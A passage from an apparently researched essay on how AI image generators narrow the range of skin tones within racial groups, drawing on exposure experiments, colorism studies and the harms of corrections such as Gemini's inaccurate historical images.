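| Equal | 45.9 | 14.7 | 22% | 19% |

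The averages are almost the same. Each portrait from Fixed is also realistic on its own, since some players do have that tone. But only about 15% of the real players are within 2 points of the average. The other 85% are visibly lighter or darker than everyone Fixed shows, so a viewer who relied on its pictures would learn the right average but underestimate how much skin tone varies within the group.

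An accurate average is tempting because it is the best single guess. If a generator always shows tone c, and the group has average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected squared difference from a random member is:

expected squared error = σ² + (c − μ)²

The expected error for Fixed is smallest when c equals μ, where it is σ². For Matched, it is 2σ², because both the picture and the person vary. A developer who scored each portrait by its closeness to a random player would therefore prefer Fixed. That would be a mistake, because the best guess for one person, repeated in every portrait, does not describe the whole group.

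Equal is wrong in a different way. It shows about three times as many players lighter than 60 as there really are, and about two and a half times as many darker than 30. Viewers could overestimate how common these tones are, but they wouldn't get the idea that all players look alike.

Equal has an advantage when people see only a few pictures. A set of four portraits from Matched has a 27% chance of including someone with an L* above 60, compared with 63% for a set from Equal. Equal is therefore a reasonable choice for a small set of pictures meant to show that light-skinned Black players exist, but Matched is better for illustrating what the league looks like.

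Fixed is the clearest case of a generator that spreads a stereotype, but Matched could spread one too. It could produce the right overall range of skin tones and still put the darker people in poor neighbourhoods and the lighter ones in offices. The thought experiment also doesn't show that every generator should copy reality. Mucher and colleagues say that what counts as an "unbiased" generator is a normative question, and they decline to answer it. They compare the racial mix of the images with census data and leave it to institutions to decide which differences are unfair.

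### What viewers learn from generated faces

The most relevant experiments are by AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They first examined a small sample of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of Middle Eastern people by eye. Nearly all the men had brown skin and beards, and the women had almost identical skin tones and wore traditional dress.

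AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of six races and used face-recognition software to score how similar the faces within each race were, with 1 as the maximum. Middle Eastern faces resembled each other most, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces resembled each other least. After they trained the generator further on varied photographs from Flickr, the Middle Eastern average fell to 0.41. The scores describe whole faces, so they do not isolate how much of the similarity came from skin tone. They also compare races and generators only with one another, not with real people.

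AlDahoul and colleagues then ran four preregistered survey experiments with American residents whose first language was English. Participants looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each, and finally estimated a percentage.

| Experiment | Pictures from the original generator | More varied pictures | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and race | All White | One person of each of six races | Workers in an occupation who are White |
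| Occupation and gender | All men | Half men, half women | Workers in an occupation who are men |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Different amounts of facial hair | Middle Eastern men with beards |
| Middle Eastern women | All with covered heads | Half with covered heads | Middle Eastern women who cover their heads |

For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. Compared with this group, people who saw the varied pictures gave lower estimates in all four experiments, and people who saw the original pictures gave higher estimates in all but the one on occupation and race, where the difference was not significant. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist.

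These results support the claim that pictures can change people's beliefs about beards, head coverings and gender. The direction of the effects is clearer than their size, because AlDahoul and colleagues planned their samples to detect a medium effect (half a standard deviation) and plot the estimates with significance levels. Participants gave their estimates right after seeing the pictures, and some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. A lower estimate is more accurate only if people's usual estimates are too high, which is a separate question from whether pictures can change them.

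In the experiments with Middle Eastern faces, participants described the skin tone of each person they saw, but they were never asked how widely they thought skin tones vary among Middle Eastern people. The final question was about beards or head coverings. Even a question about skin tone would not have isolated the effect of a wider range of tones, because the more varied pictures also differed from the originals in several facial features.

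*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes another exposure experiment, in which people saw either abstract patterns or Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men. The researchers balanced the test photographs of Black, Asian and White people for how typical of their race they looked. That was sensible for a study of race and occupation, but it removed the variation needed to study typical looks.

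None of these experiments varied the range of skin tones alone. Researchers could do so by recolouring one set of faces twice, keeping the average lightness the same but using a narrow spread of tones in one version and a realistic spread in the other. Each participant would view one version, then mark on a palette all the tones they would expect in the group. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasts. Researchers could also ask whether unusually light or dark people "really" belong to the group, which would test the "should" in Wilson and colleagues' argument.

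The effect would probably depend on how much viewers already know. Suppose someone believes that a share p₀ of a group has some feature, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from n₀ earlier examples. After seeing n pictures, k of them with the feature, a simple Bayesian estimate is:

new estimate = (n₀p₀ + k) / (n₀ + n)

Suppose a person estimates from 20 examples that 60% of the men in a group have beards. After seeing six more men, all bearded, the person raises the estimate to 69%. If the original estimate were based on 200 examples, it would rise only to 61%. Uniform pictures should therefore mislead people most about groups they rarely meet. People may not treat generated pictures as fair samples of a population, but AlDahoul and colleagues' result for the AI label suggests that they do not discount them much.

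### Harm without a change of belief

Pictures can also upset people without changing anyone's beliefs. Wang and colleagues distinguish *pragmatic* harm, a change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group, from *experiential* harm, the bad feelings people report. They randomly assigned participants to photo-search results containing different kinds of mistake. Some mistakes matched a gender stereotype, such as wrongly finding an oven in a woman's photograph, while others contradicted one or were unrelated to any.

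Mistakes that matched a stereotype had little immediate effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. But participants reported considerably more experiential harm from these mistakes than from others, and women reported more than men. These results are compatible with those of AlDahoul and colleagues, who asked for a percentage directly related to the pictures. Here, a few mistakes about ovens would have had to shift general views about women, which most people have held for years.

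Wang and colleagues also found that researchers cannot assume an association is a stereotype. They asked 80 people about 80 kinds of object. Only 13 objects seemed stereotypical of a gender to most of those asked, and 18 seemed stereotypical to nobody. A similar survey could establish which skin tones people regard as stereotypical of a racial group, and whether seeing them repeated bothers members of that group. Wilson and colleagues suggest that repeated associations between skin tones and stigmatised identities could lower the self-esteem of people who do not feel represented, but they did not measure this.

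But feelings are an imperfect guide to what developers should correct. Men in Wang and colleagues' study tended to rate the software's error as more harmful when it wrongly detected cosmetics in pictures of men than in pictures of women, perhaps because the error threatened their masculinity. Similarly, some viewers might dislike an accurate picture of a group because it contradicts their stereotype.

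Generated faces can also hurt real people who are judged alongside them. In a hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 Americans rated job applicants with fixed written qualifications. Some participants saw attractive generated faces mixed in with the real candidates, and others saw only real faces. The first group rated the same real candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, and advanced 72.5% of them to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the second group. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

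The researchers in that experiment chose generated faces that were far more attractive than the real ones (5.75 against 2.99 on a seven-point scale), and they did not vary skin tone. The result shows that generated faces can affect decisions about other people, but it is not evidence that a uniform skin tone does.

### The cost of looking typical

The harm claim has better support from research on how people treat those who look typical of a racial group. Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink review several such studies in *The effects of category and physical features on stereotyping and evaluation*. In the best known, Blair, Judd and Chapleau (2004) examined prison sentences in Florida after the state had limited judges' discretion. Whether a defendant was Black or White no longer affected the sentence. But within each group, defendants with more "Afrocentric" features, such as darker skin, a wider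 nose and thicker lips, received longer sentences.

Defendants one standard deviation above the average for these features received sentences seven to eight months longer than those one standard deviation below it, after adjusting for race and criminal record. A comparison of Black and White defendants would not have shown this difference. In a study of Pennsylvania cases eligible for the death penalty, Black defendants whose victims were White were also more likely to be sentenced to death if they looked more stereotypically Black.

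Neither result isolates skin tone, because raters judged the whole face. Maddox and Gray (2002) asked about skin tone more directly, by having people list the traits that stereotypes attach to lighter- and darker-skinned Black people. Participants listed more traits stereotypical of Black people, more negative traits and fewer positive traits for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people.

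Colorism is unequal treatment by skin tone, which can occur within a racial group as well as between groups. It is a main subject of research for Ellis Monk, the sociologist who created the Monk scale. His 2015 paper *The cost of color* examines skin colour, discrimination and health among African Americans. Colorism may involve hue as well as lightness. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which people with yellower skin were more likely to experience discrimination. Colorism can also affect which people image generators present as desirable. Wilson and colleagues mention an investigation of three generators in which only 9% of images of "a beautiful woman" showed dark skin.

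Skin tone does not explain every such pattern. Alvero and colleagues' software scored faces generated for "White" as more attractive than those generated for "Black", by 0.61 standard deviations on one measure and 0.74 on another. Adjusting for lightness, apparent age, facial fat and blur left gaps of 0.58 and 0.76. The generators, the scoring software or both seem to have been biased towards White faces in ways that lighter skin does not explain.

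In this research, "typical" can mean either close to the group's average or strongly marked by the features that distinguish it from other groups. Ma and colleagues tested which kind of face brings stereotypes to mind more. They briefly showed 81 White students a Black or White man's face, then a string of letters, and measured how quickly the students recognised it as a word. If a Black face speeds up recognition of a word stereotypical of Black people, the face has presumably activated the stereotype.

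For negative words, faces rated least typical of their race had no detectable effect (a score of −0.004), while faces of average typicality scored 0.027 and the most typical scored 0.015. The average faces thus activated negative stereotypes most, which is a reason for concern about a generator like Fixed. But all the faces were fairly typical, with mean ratings of 76, 80 and 85 out of 100 for the low, average and high groups, and the ratings covered the whole face. A comparable experiment on skin tone could give a different result.

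These studies show that a person's looks can affect how others treat them, but not that pictures caused the treatment, and the sentencing studies are older than image generators. All of these studies also concern people who look typical of their group, whereas a standard for how members should look puts the most pressure on people who look atypical. A darker-skinned Black defendant may face a longer sentence, while a lighter-skinned Black woman may have to convince others that she is Black. A study designed to detect only one of these harms could miss the other.

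### Real differences and the need for recognition

Average skin tones differ between racial groups, but this is no reason to prefer Fixed, because Matched shows the difference equally well. Black and non-Black players in the basketball portraits differ by 19 points of L* on average. In a random sample of 20 players from each group, the standard error of that difference would be less than 3 points, so realistic variety would hardly hide it. Fixed, however, removes the overlap between the two groups, whose lightness curves share about 27% of their area.

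The objection also fails when the average skin tone in the pictures is wrong. Stable Diffusion XL made Black people considerably darker than the real groups available for comparison, which exaggerates the difference. The objection is more persuasive for populations whose skin tones vary less, such as East Asians taken separately from other Asians, because a narrow range of tones is more accurate for them.

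Someone illustrating a story may also need readers to recognise a person's race at a glance. This is a reasonable concern for a single picture without a caption, especially of a Black person, since skin colour strongly affects whether people see a face as Black or White. But people of the same race don't all need similar skin tones to be recognisable, and facial features, hair, names and captions can provide cues too. If a generator left out every Black player with an L* above 60, the standard deviation of L* among the remaining players would still be about 9.0, or 87% of the original. Even this mild rule, however, would remove the light-skinned Black women whom the stereotype already obscures.

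Users will not necessarily demand more accurate images. Participants in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) worried that generators would spread stereotypes, yet often preferred images that felt relatable, suited the context or looked good, even when these were less accurate. In another study, which Wilson and colleagues cite, users preferred Stable Diffusion XL's images in 37% of cases and Stable Diffusion 2.1's in 7%, although XL's skin tones were less varied. They were presumably judging overall image quality, but training a generator on such preferences would not ensure that its range of skin tones was realistic.

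### Corrections that go wrong

Attempts to make pictures more diverse can make them less accurate. In 2024 Google suspended image generation in its Gemini chatbot after it produced pictures of German soldiers from 1943 with dark skin. Critics of diversity measures can fairly cite this example.

One of AlDahoul and colleagues' own corrections shows how such a mistake could arise. The language model GPT-4 processes each request before it reaches the generator and, if the request does not specify a race or gender, adds one at random. GPT-4 also checks whether the text mentions a country, nationality, race or ethnicity, presumably to avoid changing requests that already limit who should appear. A system without a good check could add a random race to a request about a historical army.

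The Gemini pictures are a reason to choose the right target, not to accept uniform skin tones. They showed the wrong mix of people for a particular time and place, which is Equal's mistake on a larger scale. Matched would have given nearly all the soldiers light skin, as in the real army, and varied their tones as much as the real soldiers' tones varied. Google's mistake therefore doesn't contradict the complaint that Stable Diffusion shows too narrow a range of tones for some racial groups.

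A subtler danger is that widening the range of skin tones will make dark-skinned people lighter on average. Suppose a generator depicts every Black person with an L* (lightness) of 45. Replacing a fifth of the pictures with people at 65 gives a standard deviation of 8.0, but raises the average to 49. Replacing a tenth with people at 65 and a tenth with people at 25 gives a slightly larger standard deviation, 8.9, and leaves the average at 45. The first correction adds only lighter people, which could worsen colorism in a society that already favours lighter skin.

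A generator that showed all human skin tones equally often for every racial group would have a similar effect. If those tones run from an L* of 20 to 75, the average for each group would be 47.5. Generated Black people would then be about 7 points lighter on average than the Black volunteers in Iowa, and generated White people about 17 points darker than the White volunteers. This would erase most of the real difference between the groups.

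A developer can widen the range of skin tones within a group without making the group lighter. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed Black people with lighter and more varied skin than XL did, but of the newer systems that Mucher and colleagues tested, the one with the most varied tones also showed the darkest Black people. A developer therefore has to check the average tone as well as the spread, and count how many of the darkest-skinned people remain.
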